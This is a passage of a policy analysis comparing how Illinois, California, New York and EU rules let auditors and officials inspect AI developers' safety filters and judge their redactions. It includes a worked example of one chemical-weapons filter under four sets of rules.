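Officials who receive a company's account of its filter still have to check whether it is true. Illinois gives this job to auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks, reports and redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty might not meet these conditions, because Faculty's owner runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

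An auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. This doesn't automatically include the filter. If the framework promises a filter that catches 90% of requests for help with chemical weapons, the auditor can hardly check that promise without the test results, and may well need the filter too. But if the framework never mentions the filter, the developer can argue that the auditor doesn't need to see it.

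The redaction clause is in the section that the auditor checks, and this may be the most useful part of the law. The law permits a redaction only if it is necessary on one of the listed grounds, and the auditor can read the hidden text and decide whether it was. For example, if a developer cites public safety to redact a catch rate of 40%, the auditor can report that the developer broke the law.

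Developers can still require the auditor to read the material on their premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make leaks less likely, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to check several thousand patterns against test results.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audited developer makes the redactions, so it initially decides which of the auditor's criticisms the public can read. It may redact only on the permitted grounds, and the ban on misleading statements about compliance should discourage a dishonest summary.

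State officials receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law does not explicitly give any Illinois agency a right to the unredacted copy, although the developer must keep that copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain unredacted audit reports occasionally, because it exempted any in their possession from the state's freedom of information law.

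### Auditors without mandatory audits

According to a digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's bill would have required audits every year from 2030, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of the audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

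California has since regulated the auditors instead. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the AI audits that the law covers. They must be independent of the company they audit, and the public can report misconduct. The auditor gives its report to the company. The digest mentions no requirement that developers hire an auditor, that auditors be allowed to see a filter, or that anyone publish the report.

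The rules on auditor independence also became weaker during drafting. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the digest of the final version mentions only a ban during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

A second law, SB 813, sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems from January 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments clarifying that a developer doesn't have to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit before releasing a system in California.

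The White House also took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives an auditor no legal right to inspect a classifier and the public no legal right to the findings.

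### One filter under four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer filters requests about chemical weapons. It publishes a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% but withholds the filter's 4,000 patterns. It operates in all three states and has signed the European code.

| | Must it publish the error rates? | Must it explain why the patterns are missing? | Who outside the company can see the patterns? |
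|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Only if it redacts them from a required document | Nobody has an express right |
| New York, from 2027 | No, unless the new office requires it | Same as California | Nobody has an express right |
| European Union | Not as such, though its summary must describe the results of its risk assessment in general terms | No | The AI Office can ask for further information |
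| Illinois, from 2028 | No | Same as California | The auditor, if reasonably necessary |

The developer has published more than any of the four laws requires, which exposes it to legal risk. All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the developer's own later tests showed a catch rate of 60% and it kept advertising 90%, it could face a penalty. The bans exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a figure that turns out to be wrong despite careful testing should not lead to a penalty.

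The developer must also comply with its own framework, so putting the 90% figure there would commit it further. If it promised to keep the catch rate above 90% and then let it fall lower by loosening the filter to reduce false alarms, it would be in violation unless it changed the framework first. It would have to publish any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This commitment makes a framework with a number much more useful to outsiders, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving the number out. New York's new office could remove the disadvantage of including the number by requiring it from every developer.

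In the European Union, the developer would have to describe the filter and its known weaknesses to the AI Office. For example, if the developer knew that the filter missed requests in Danish, it should tell the AI Office, but could leave this out of the public summary because people could use it to get past the filter.

### Reading the reasons for a real redaction

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up shows that a redaction can be hard to interpret even when the company discusses it openly. Anthropic defended its redactions in that study as a way to protect both trade secrets and public safety.

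The same facts could support both grounds. A method that speeds up research is valuable to Anthropic for the same reason that it would be dangerous in a competitor's hands. A reader who knows only these two grounds can't tell which passages Anthropic would still have hidden if it had no competitors. Circumvention isn't relevant here because the study wasn't about a filter.

Trade secrecy and the risk of circumvention are easier to separate as reasons for redaction when the redacted material is a filter. A competitor's safety team could read a list of patterns without helping anyone evade them, so a developer worried only about circumvention could share the list with that team under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer refuses, trade secrecy is probably part of the reason.

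Anthropic's first paper on its Constitutional Classifiers gives system security as the reason for omitting details. This plainly refers to preventing circumvention, but the paper gives the same reason for all the omitted details, so a reader can't tell whether it is the real reason for each one.

When American government agencies release a document under the federal Freedom of Information Act, they normally print the number of the legal exemption beside each deletion. A developer could similarly label each redaction with its grounds under SB 53, such as "trade secret" or "public safety". Readers would still have to trust the labels, but an auditor in Illinois could check each one.
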